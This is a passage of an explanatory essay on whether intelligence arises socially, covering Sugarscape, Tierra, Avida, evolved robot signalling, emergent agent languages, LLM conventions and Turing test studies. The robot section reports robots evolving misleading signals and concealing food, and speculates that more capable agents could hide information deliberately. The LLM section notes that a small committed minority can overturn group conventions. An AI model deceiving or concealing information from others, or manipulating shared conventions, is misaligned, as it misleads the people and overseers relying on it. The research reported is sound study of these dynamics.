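Epstein and Axtell found that the distribution of wealth, meaning stored sugar, was fairly symmetrical at first and became highly skewed, with a few agents holding a great deal. Small differences add up. If two agents each gather three units a step, but one burns one unit and the other burns three, after 50 steps the first will have saved 100 units and the second nothing. Agents with above-average wealth often had both good vision and a low metabolism, and the very richest had also started on good ground and lived long. Income, the amount gathered minus the amount burned, was much less unequal.

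A less expected pattern appeared in one run, when the agents formed waves that travelled diagonally across the grid even though each could move only north, south, east or west. When Epstein and Axtell added a second good, spice, and let neighbours trade, the same land supported more agents, but wealth became more unequal.

In experiments that MIT Technology Review described, the skewed distribution of wealth appeared under many variations of the rules and the environment. But many different distributions are skewed, and *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (2018) notes that wealth in Sugarscape does not perfectly follow Pareto's law, a specific mathematical curve that economists often use to describe real wealth. And if many different rules produce inequality, then finding inequality in a real society does little to show which of those rules are at work there.

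### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Epstein made the method a standard for social science: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means generating it from a population of agents that interact locally. Much of economics and game theory fails this standard. A theorist may prove that nobody has a reason to leave some arrangement once everyone is in it, but the proof does not show how people would get there.

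Epstein's formula does not hold in reverse, because he regarded a set of rules that generates a pattern as only a candidate explanation for it. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a realistic fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow.

The main objection to inferring causes from these models is that quite different rules can produce the same pattern. Schelling had already shown this in an experiment where each counter needed three neighbours of its own kind, however many of the other kind were nearby. The board ended up about as segregated as it had when the rule was to avoid being outnumbered. Someone who saw only the final board could not tell whether the residents disliked being in a minority or wanted some company of their own kind. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the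 overall pattern.

Epstein replies that every science has competing theories and needs further evidence to choose among them. For agent-based models, that evidence could come from laboratory experiments on how people make decisions. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) also proposes looking for rival explanations on purpose. Researchers would specify the pattern to be explained and some basic ingredients for rules, and an evolutionary algorithm would search for combinations that generate the pattern.

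Requiring a model to reproduce a more detailed pattern can also rule out some candidate rules. In real cities, segregated and mixed areas exist side by side, which Schelling's model does not reproduce. *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation* (Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues) used an evolutionary search and found that such patterns could appear when the rules for moving house included social factors besides racial preference. This suggests that the simplest version of Schelling's rules does not fully explain those cities, but it does not prove that the new rules are correct.

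Sometimes a model is more informative when it fails to reproduce what happened. Epstein describes a project to simulate the history of the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until they disappeared from it around 1300. The researchers reconstructed the valley's water, soil and droughts year by year, and gave simulated households rules for choosing farmland and homes. The simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one did, but some households always remained. This suggests that the valley could still have fed people, and that those who left had other reasons, perhaps cultural or institutional. The inference depends on the household rules, since different rules might have emptied the simulated valley without any cultural cause.

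### Why the agents did not become more intelligent

Agent-based modellers had good reasons to keep their agents simple. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* that modellers look for the smallest set of assumptions that will produce a pattern. If Schelling's counters had planned ahead, it would have been hard to tell whether the segregation came from their planning or from the way their moves affected one another.

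The same choice made the models nearly useless for building minds. A Sugarscape agent follows the same rule for finding sugar at step one million as at step one. Epstein and Axtell added reproduction, culture, credit and disease, but they had to write the rules for each themselves. Although the society could develop in ways they had not foreseen, its agents could not invent new kinds of behaviour. Agents with fixed rules can create challenges for one another, but they cannot learn from those challenges, so no autocurriculum forms.

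Writing in more intelligence by hand was also hard. Holme and Tsvetkova reproduce a list, by Kathleen Carley and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, of what an agent would need to stand in for a person in a simulated organisation. It includes perceiving and moving objects, remembering people and places, dividing up tasks, and asking and answering questions. Carley and Newell said they had achieved everything on the list except "social analysis", meaning a model of the other agents and of the organisation. According to the social theory of intelligence, this ability matters most. Much later, researchers replaced the hand-written rules with language models, in versions of Sugarscape and as stand-ins for people, but those agents are already intelligent when the simulation starts.

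A program can also discover the rules itself, and even in Axelrod's simple game this works better than writing them by hand. Knight and colleagues entered the old programs in a tournament with 272 strategies. Automated training had produced 11 of the top 16, and the best of the old programs, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The trained strategies had become very good at deciding when to cooperate, but the game has only two possible moves, so there was nothing else for them to learn.

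## Evolution experiments with programs and robots

Automated training had improved those strategies by scoring them in a game that people designed. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs to evolve without being scored. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) thought, like Langton, that the standard of success had to emerge within the system, because organisms left to themselves would find ways to exploit one another that no programmer would think of. He therefore built a world of self-copying programs, where those that copy themselves well become common.

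### Tierra and its parasites

The programs in Ray's world, Tierra, compete for memory, which serves as their living space, and for processor time, which serves as their energy. Each run started with one program of 80 instructions, which Ray had written while debugging the system. This program could only copy itself. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and copies soon filled it.

A "slicer" gave each program a short turn on the processor. Once the memory was 80% full, a "reaper" began deleting programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that kept producing errors. The system also occasionally flipped a random bit, so some copies differed from their parents. Ordinary machine code almost never survives such a change, so Ray designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. Its programs find a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a label, a short pattern of zeros and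 ones, rather than by using its exact address. The system ran on a simulated computer, partly because Ray worried that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate.

The original program reproduced in four steps:

1. It found the labels at its beginning (1111) and its end (1110), and worked out its own length from them.
2. It reserved a block of memory of that length.
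3. It ran its copying routine, labelled 1100, which copied the instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It divided, and the copy got its own turns on the processor.

Changing a single bit could produce a parasite. If the label 1100 becomes 1110, the program has a second end marker about halfway along. It then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Ray had stopped programs only from writing over one another, not from reading and running one another's code. The short program searches for the label 1100, finds it in a neighbour and uses that program's copying routine. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

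Short programs take less time to copy, so the parasites multiplied faster than their hosts where conditions favoured small size. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine within reach. They produced errors and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

Hosts with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and parasites with 51 instructions later evolved that overcame it. Some programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never handed back control, and the parasite's processor then copied the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Among these, Ray found programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only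 next to others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control along. Cheaters of 27 instructions later settled between the cooperating programs and captured control as it passed between them.

This is an example of an autocurriculum, because each new kind of program created the problem that the next one solved. The parasites also seem to have preserved variety. When Ray switched off mutation and let hosts of 20 different sizes compete, only eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated this with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite's.

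Everything that evolved in Tierra was a more efficient way of getting copied, because nothing else affected survival. In Ray's longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. He never saw those communities evolve much larger programs. Like later systems of its kind, Tierra eventually stopped producing anything new.

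### Avida and the need for intermediate steps

Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, brings back a reward chosen by the designer. Like Tierra's, its programs copy themselves with errors, but they get extra processor time for performing certain logical operations on numbers. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution can produce an ability that needs many parts working together.

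The most complex operation they rewarded was EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs could use 26 instructions, and the only logical operation among them was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. A program needs at least five NAND steps to compute EQU, and the shortest one the researchers wrote by hand took 19 instructions.

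Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations for nearly 16,000 generations. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but had no logical abilities. Programs earned extra processing time for performing the logical operation EQU or any of eight simpler operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then changed which operations earned a reward.

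| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler ones | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded for EQU alone failed to evolve it, even though they produced an average of about 21 million different programs each, compared with 12 million in the populations with every reward. Without rewards for the simpler operations, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could be built. No particular piece was essential, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations with one or two of these rewards missing.

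Lenski and colleagues could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line. The change just before it had destroyed the ability to compute NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost EQU, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed this route.

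The experiment shows that blind variation and selection can build something complicated if useful steps lead up to it. In Clune's example of selecting bacteria by IQ test, the difficulty is that there are no such early steps. The experiment is weaker evidence for the social route, because the steps came from the researchers rather than from the other programs. Once a program performed all nine operations, it had no more rewarded operations to discover.

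### Why novelty levels off

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Artificial-life researchers want open-ended evolution in software, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. They have not agreed on what would count. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some accept a continual supply of novelty, while others also require complexity to grow without a limit fixed in advance. The simulated world Geb passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution in the 2000s, but researchers dispute whether the test captures what is remarkable about life on Earth.

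Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any open-ended system must meet:

1. An individual has to do something non-trivial before it may reproduce. On Earth, it has to build and maintain a working reproductive system. The very first individual must be able to do this too.
2. New individuals create new ways of meeting that requirement. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
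3. Individuals decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals limits how large or complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley tested the second condition, which is close to the central claim of the social theory. In their simulated world, Chromaria, coloured creatures look for a place to plant themselves. A creature can reproduce only if the colours of its body roughly match the colours of the spot it chooses. Planted creatures stay where they are, so a creature with a new colour scheme gives later ones somewhere new to settle. In the control runs, the creatures could not see one another and saw only the coloured border and the white background.

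After 50,000 reproductions, the normal worlds had filled with spreading groups of different colours, and the control worlds had stagnated. Creatures' routes also varied more in the normal worlds, by a factor of about 3.4 in one setting and 2.5 in the other. The difference was statistically significant, with five runs per version in each setting. This isn't very surprising, since the control removed the only source of new places to plant. The runs were also too short to show that novelty would continue indefinitely. More interestingly, every creature in Chromaria that plants successfully gets a turn to reproduce. If creatures can create opportunities for one another without competing, rivalry may matter less than the theory of autocurricula suggests.

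### Larger worlds and recent attempts

These worlds may have been too small and simple. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to build a richer one without simulating billions of years of physics and chemistry, which would be computationally infeasible. Their agents have neural networks and must eat to survive, and their offspring inherit slightly altered copies of those networks. The agents can change the land, send messages and program robots. The researchers proved that, in an unlimited world, the robots could carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. They also programmed some robots by hand to fertilise land and carry agents.

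In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents made a diagonal strip of fertile land and travelled along it, while robots moving along the same strip helped to produce food. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the strip collapsed. Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use. The description is fair, but the agents developed nothing close to the mathematics or machinery that their world allowed.

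Lu and colleagues then varied the number of agents, and with it the computing power, from 32 to 256. With 32 agents they saw no meaningful patterns, and with more agents large stripes appeared across the land. Energy use per agent stayed roughly flat in populations below 256, but at 256 it repeatedly rose and crashed as the agents exhausted their main source of food. Messages gradually gained influence over behaviour in the smaller populations but had almost none at 256, perhaps because too many senders were producing noise. Adding agents therefore produced bigger patterns but did not clearly make the agents more capable. The evidence is limited, since each run used a single graphics processor and results varied wildly with the starting conditions. It is also hard to predict from an eightfold increase what a millionfold increase would do, and evolving a human-level mind might require an even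 larger one.

The attempts of 2025 and 2026 have not overcome the obstacle. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) began with a conventional fitness function, a score that decides which organisms reproduce, and gradually removed it. Organisms then had to stay within limits on resources, and longer genomes required more resources to maintain. Evolution remained active in seven of 12 runs, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. In all seven, however, the organisms' measured complexity levelled off within the same narrow range.

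Sharma next let organisms deposit a long-lasting chemical that changed the world they shared. In the control runs, depositing carried the same penalty but released no chemical. After 50,000 generations, the ten runs with the chemical were no more complex than the ten without it, because the organisms had not evolved any response to it. This suggests that letting organisms change a shared world does not make them more complex if the changes don't affect which ones survive. Sharma suspects that the fixed laws of such worlds are the deeper problem and plans to let the laws evolve too, which resembles Clune's proposal to generate environments automatically.

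*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. Beyond a critical threshold, the complexity of the simulated technology in some runs grew faster and faster until it passed 10,000, the limit of the simulation. The model helps to explain when culture might begin to develop rapidly. But the modellers defined complexity themselves, and an increase in it does not show that agents can invent things.

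Other researchers bring in ideas from outside the simulation. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, repeatedly proposes a new target, and a search adjusts the simulation to match it. This produced more novelty from one round to the next, but the model learned its ideas from human material, as did the language-model agents in worlds such as *TerraLingua* (2026).

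### When robots signal honestly

Evolution experiments have been much more successful on the narrower question of how agents that share a world come to treat one another. Some of the clearest results come from Dario Floreano, Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Lausanne, Switzerland, who evolved the controllers of small wheeled robots. They ran the evolution in detailed physical simulations, because hundreds of generations would have taken far too long with real robots. When they loaded evolved controllers into real robots, the behaviour was the same as in simulation.

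Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten robots at a time in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light that others could see. A robot lost no points for using the light, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it could lose its place.

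The robots started with random controllers, so the blue light had no meaning at first. The researchers evolved them for 500 generations and varied two things between experiments. Colonies consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the parents of the next generation came from either the best 20% of individual robots or the best 20% of colonies. Each of the four combinations had 20 separate populations of 100 colonies each.

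| | Parents from the best colonies | Parents from the best individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals, better foraging | Useful signals, better foraging |
| Unrelated robots | Useful signals, better foraging | Misleading signals, worse foraging |

The comparison in each case is with colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Either relatedness or selection of whole colonies was therefore enough to produce useful signals. Among clones from the best colonies, 12 of the 20 populations came to light up near the food and eight near the poison. The populations that signalled food scored higher, averaging 260 against 197. None of those that signalled poison switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signal would have misled the others while they kept their old response.

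Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, robots still tended to approach blue light, even though it now led them away from the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest this response likely spread early on, when the robots flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light was there, and approaching it helped them find the food. Once the response was common, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by shining its light somewhere else.

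Judging agents by how their group performs can encourage honesty but make it harder to select for skill. Among the colonies with disabled lights, unrelated robots under colony selection were the worst foragers of the four groups. A likely reason is that a poor forager in a good colony reproduced as readily as the better foragers around it.

### How competing robots came to hide food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009), Mitri, Floreano and Keller looked more closely at the combination that had produced misleading signals. They again put unrelated robots in groups of ten and bred from the best 20% of individuals, in 20 separate populations.

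The researchers first made all the robots flash at random throughout the experiment. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, the area around it grew brighter. The light therefore revealed where the food was, even though the flashes were random, and robots evolved to approach the light.

Mitri and colleagues then let the flashing evolve. Blue light revealed the most about the food's location at generation 16, and soon afterwards it revealed much less. After about 50 generations, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or elsewhere. Only competition for places at the food pushed robots to conceal it, since no rule penalised giving away its location.

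But the robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up beside it, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. This is because concealment weakens the selection pressure that produced it. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up beside the food attracts fewer competitors and loses less. Eventually selection against such robots is so weak that mutation produces them as fast as selection removes them.

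Mitri and colleagues tested whether a high mutation rate was responsible by cutting it to a hundredth of its original value for the second half of the run. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but they were also better at finding it. More of them gathered there, so the light revealed about as much as before.

### Hamilton's rule

In both experiments, relatedness mattered because a robot that helps a clone helps to spread its own genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had expressed this idea as an inequality in 1964. Altruism, meaning behaviour that helps another at a cost to oneself, should spread when

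*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success. The relatedness *r* is how much more likely the two are to share genes than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings and 0 for unrelated individuals.

Suppose a helper loses 1 unit (*c*) and the recipient gains 4 (*b*). Helping should spread between full siblings, whose relatedness (*r*) is 0.5, because *rb* − *c* is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. It should die out between cousins, whose relatedness is 0.125, because 0.125 × 4 − 1 = −0.5. In general, helping should spread whenever *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 0.25 in this example.

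Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of an animal's behaviour, so they have found it hard to test the rule precisely. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set these values themselves in a simulation. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept the reward or gave it up, in which case the other seven shared a reward of a different size. The researchers controlled the cost *c* and the benefit *b* by changing the two rewards, and controlled relatedness by choosing how many robots in a group were clones of one another. For example, a group with seven copies of one robot and one copy of another had an average relatedness of about 0.75.

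They combined five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*) and evolved 20 populations for each combination, 500 in all. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed close to its initial level of 50% on average but drifted up or down in individual populations, as expected if selection favoured neither choice.

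The rule held even though the robots violated some assumptions that biologists usually make when they apply it. Many mutations had large effects, and in almost 60% of the cases tested, the effect of one mutation depended on another gene. However, the experiment was favourable to the rule in one important respect, because the benefit of sharing an item was always the same, whatever the other robots did. In nature, two helpers together may achieve much more than twice what one achieves alone, which makes *b* difficult to define.

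*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same basic contrast with a different set-up, in which robots without memory foraged in pairs for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often in all ten runs. Those paired with random partners evolved to help less than expected by chance, which means they actively avoided helping.

Living together is therefore not enough to make agents honest or helpful. In the same arena and with the same kind of controller, robots evolved useful or misleading signals depending on how closely related they were and whether the researchers selected individuals or groups. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* argues more generally that robot swarms do better at the task their users set when each robot's interest matches the welfare of the group. Breeding agents through competition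 is likely to create some pressure towards concealment. Clones were honest with one another, but the experiments included no outsiders, so they don't show how such a group would treat anyone else, including people.

### What tiny controllers cannot show

The Lausanne robots had extremely simple control systems. In the 2007 experiment, ten inputs fed directly into three outputs, and only the 30 connections between them evolved. The two later experiments used 33 genes. The connections stayed fixed during a robot's life, so it could not learn from experience. It also had no way to represent what another robot knew or wanted. Floreano and colleagues call a signal deceptive when it misled other robots to the sender's benefit, without implying that the sender intended this.

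The robots' simplicity strengthens the results in one way. If 30 numbers are enough for misleading signals to evolve, then neither intelligence nor a wish to deceive is necessary, and the same pressures could act on much more capable agents. But those agents could respond in ways the robots could not. Waibel and colleagues deliberately prevented their robots from remembering past encounters, which ruled out strategies like tit-for-tat. Floreano and colleagues point out that humans are an exception to the link between kinship and communication that disadvantages the sender, possibly because people return favours and care about their reputations. Agents with good memories might likewise cooperate with strangers, even where Hamilton's rule alone would not predict it.

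More capable agents might also be better at hiding information. The robots kept giving some away because selection against doing so weakened as the others stopped paying attention. An agent that understood why the light mattered could switch it off without waiting for selection.

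## Language experiments: whether social agents understand differently

The Lausanne robots' blue light came to indicate food in some populations and poison in others, although nobody had assigned it a meaning. Agents that developed a whole language this way might understand meaning differently from a system trained on text, because their words would be tied to what they had perceived and needed. That would not necessarily make the agents easier for people to understand, although some researchers hoped it would. Their words could have definite meanings and still be unreadable to us, whereas a language model produces fluent English whether or not it grasps what the words mean.

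### The grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. A program that stores "apples are red" as linked symbols has the same problem unless some of the symbols connect to something that isn't a symbol.

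Engineers can build such a connection by hand. Steels gives the example of Shakey, one of the first AI robots, which linked its symbols to what its sensors detected. Later experiments showed that this was hard to do reliably. Designers who choose the categories in advance also supply the meaning, and Steels wanted the agents to create it themselves.

Steels based his proposal on an older sense of the word "representation", meaning an external object such as a picture, a sculpture or a sentence. Research by the psychologist Jean Piaget and others had found that children begin to make the various kinds of representation at around the same age. Steels suggested that people first make representations outside their heads and later internalise them as inner dialogue or mental images. If he is right, language helps an agent to form ideas as well as to label those it already has, and an agent with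 nobody to talk to would lack that help.

### The naming game

Before a language can do this, a group has to agree on its words. Steels studied the problem in the mid-1990s with what became known as the naming game. In a simplified version that physicists later analysed, a population has one object to name, and each agent keeps a list of words for it, which starts empty. Each round goes as follows:

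1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, chosen at random. If the list is empty, it invents a word.
3. If the hearer already has that word, the round succeeds, and both agents delete every other word from their lists.
4. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the round fails, and the hearer adds it.

Here is one possible run with three agents:

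| Round | What happens | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "bako"; B adds it | bako | bako | empty |
| 2 | C invents "tiru"; B adds it | bako | bako, tiru | tiru |
| 3 | B says "tiru" to A; A adds it | bako, tiru | bako, tiru | tiru |
| 4 | A says "tiru" to C; success | tiru | bako, tiru | tiru |
| 5 | C says "tiru" to B; success | tiru | tiru | tiru |

From then on every round succeeds, because "tiru" is the only word any agent remembers. The agents settled on it by chance. If A had said "bako" in round 4, C would have added it, all three agents would have known both words, and either could have become the shared word.

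The game shows how a whole population can reach agreement when each agent interacts with only one partner at a time. Because both players already know which object they are naming, the game doesn't explain how words get their meaning.

### The Talking Heads experiment

Steels and his colleagues removed that assumption in the Talking Heads experiment, which ran from 1999 to 2001. The heads were pairs of movable cameras pointed at a whiteboard covered with coloured shapes. The agents were programs that could load themselves into a camera, play a game and then travel over the internet to another site. There were sites in Paris, Brussels, Antwerp, London, Cambridge and Tokyo.

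In each game, the speaker picked one shape and looked for a feature, such as colour or position, that set it apart from the others in view. Agents had no ready-made concepts for this, so they made their own by dividing up the range of values from their cameras, for example into "left half" and "right half", and dividing further if that didn't set the shape apart. The speaker then said a word for the distinction, and the hearer guessed the shape. If the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right shape, and both agents adjusted how strongly they linked the word to a meaning.

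The agents built a shared vocabulary. They created about 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but the core vocabulary was only about 100 words, for ideas such as left, right, red and large. People could influence the words the agents used, either on site or online, so the language did not develop entirely without human help.

Talking Heads is good evidence that agents can ground words through social interaction. Each agent linked a word for "left" to something it had detected through a camera, and the agents worked out that link among themselves. But success in the game did not guarantee that two agents meant the same thing. If the red shape is also the one furthest to the left, a speaker can say a word meaning "red", the hearer can take it to mean "left", and both will pick the correct shape. They will discover the difference only when the red shape is not the one furthest to the left.

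The agents' words were also only weakly grounded. The agents did not need anything on the whiteboard, whereas Steels's earlier robots needed their charging station to keep running. People could interpret the words largely because the designers had chosen what the agents could measure and could inspect each agent's stored concepts.

### The codes that neural networks invent

Neural networks let researchers drop most of that built-in structure. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni gave two networks the same pair of photographs. The input to one network, the sender, also marked which photograph was the target. The sender sent a single symbol to the receiver, which had to pick the target, and both got a reward if it picked correctly. The symbols meant nothing at first, but the networks learned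 to succeed almost every time.

It was much less clear what the symbols meant. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni looked inside such networks in *How agents see things* (2018). The sender and receiver had come to represent pictures in nearly the same way, but their representations did not capture what kinds of object the pictures showed. The networks could even play the game with images of random noise. They had probably learned to compare low-level visual details, which is enough to tell two pictures apart.

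Invented codes also tend to lack the structure of human language. English speakers who know "red square" and "blue circle" can understand "blue square", because each word contributes part of the meaning. Satwik Kottur and colleagues tested for this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). One agent saw an object with a particular shape, colour and style, and another had to find out two of these by asking. The agents got nearly perfect scores, but with a large vocabulary they didn't need separate words for colours and shapes, and could use symbols more like labels for whole objects. They developed a more systematic code only after the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed the answering agent's memory.

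Word length also differs. People generally use short words for common things, but Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) that networks used their longest messages for the most frequent inputs. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart and took the speaker no effort to produce. When the researchers penalised length, the pattern began to resemble that of human languages.

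These experiments support the idea that agents which develop their own language will understand things differently, though the difference may only be a shortcut for solving the task. They are also evidence against the hope that people will understand such agents better. Agents that need to communicate develop a code that works for them, but making it resemble human language takes further constraints, such as limited memory and effort, or direct contact with human words. Lazaridou and colleagues tried contact with human words by also training the sender to label photographs with ordinary English categories. Volunteers who saw the label for the sender's symbol then picked the right photograph about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

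### Conventions among language models

Language models begin with a shared human language. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of them would still develop conventions of their own. Most experiments used 24 agents, all running on the same model. They repeated the work with four models, three from Meta's Llama family and one version of Anthropic's Claude.

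In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from the same list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. An agent could see its last five interactions, including what its partners had chosen. Agents were not told that they belonged to a larger group, so they had no reason to seek agreement across the population.

The populations still agreed on a letter. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. With three of the four models, this happened by about the 15th round, and groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. The simple naming game predicted the overall course well.

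In the simple model every name has the same chance of winning, but among the language models some letters won much more often than others. Sometimes this was because the individual agents preferred those letters. When the whole alphabet was available, populations always settled on A, because nearly every agent chose it first. But a population could also favour one letter when its individual agents had no such preference.

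To find out how, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is indistinguishable from chance, and about 56% of the time by their third. The bias came from how the agents reacted to their experience. Agents that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. Agents with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage, and each success with M made the next more likely.

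Testing a single agent with no history therefore cannot reveal the bias, much as looking at one counter could not reveal the segregation in Schelling's model. Developers who check language models for bias mostly test them one at a time.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions that had already formed. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of only one letter, then added a minority of committed agents that always played the other. A large enough minority converted everyone else. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Among the language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population favoured. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, where one committed agent was enough. With Llama 3.1, a population that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

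These results show that language models can form conventions that nobody programmed, and that a small group may be able to manipulate those conventions. They provide little evidence about understanding, since the letters did not stand for anything. The set-up was also much simpler than any real setting, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. All the agents in a population ran on one model, and any two were equally likely to meet.

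### A prediction about the Turing test

The social theory of intelligence also made a prediction about machines talking to people, and researchers have now had a chance to check it. Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, claimed that a machine could not pass for a person in the Turing test "over any period of extended time" unless it was embedded in society. The sociologist of science Harry Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, wrote that no machine would pass a well-designed test without being embedded in "lived social life", and that nobody had any idea how to achieve this. He did not think the machine would need much of a body.

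Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argued in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* that to converse like a person, a machine has to recognise the social situation, respond suitably and draw on a lot of shared knowledge that people rarely spell out. Humans learn all this as they grow into a culture, so no designer could simply write it into a program. They allowed that one could "compile" the results of such learning into a fixed program, which might pass a short test. In a longer test, they thought, the program would resemble a patient who can no longer form new memories. Such a patient seems normal at first, but the problem soon becomes apparent.

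Language models have since passed the five-minute version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. They picked Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't merely guessing.

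Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When told only to convince the judge that they were human, they did much worse, winning 36% and 38% of games. Judges who were students at the same university as the human participants could have asked about campus life, but they too chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games.

### Longer and stricter tests

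Edmonds had a longer test than five minutes in mind, so Jones and Bergen (2026) added 15-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with a typical conversation containing 22 messages. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, passed at 59%, and Llama 3.1 stayed at 56%. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, which might suggest that longer conversations help the judges, but *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that the model and the length changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

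The longest games took place in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do poorly there because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier research of the same kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The researchers asked a model to write the instructions for ChatGPT 5.2 instead of writing a character for it themselves. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, as would be expected from guessing.

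Many judges were misled by what they thought only a human could do. In 23 exchanges, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong 15 times, and undecided in the other six. So the model had picked up the kind of informal, local competence that supposedly requires living in a community.

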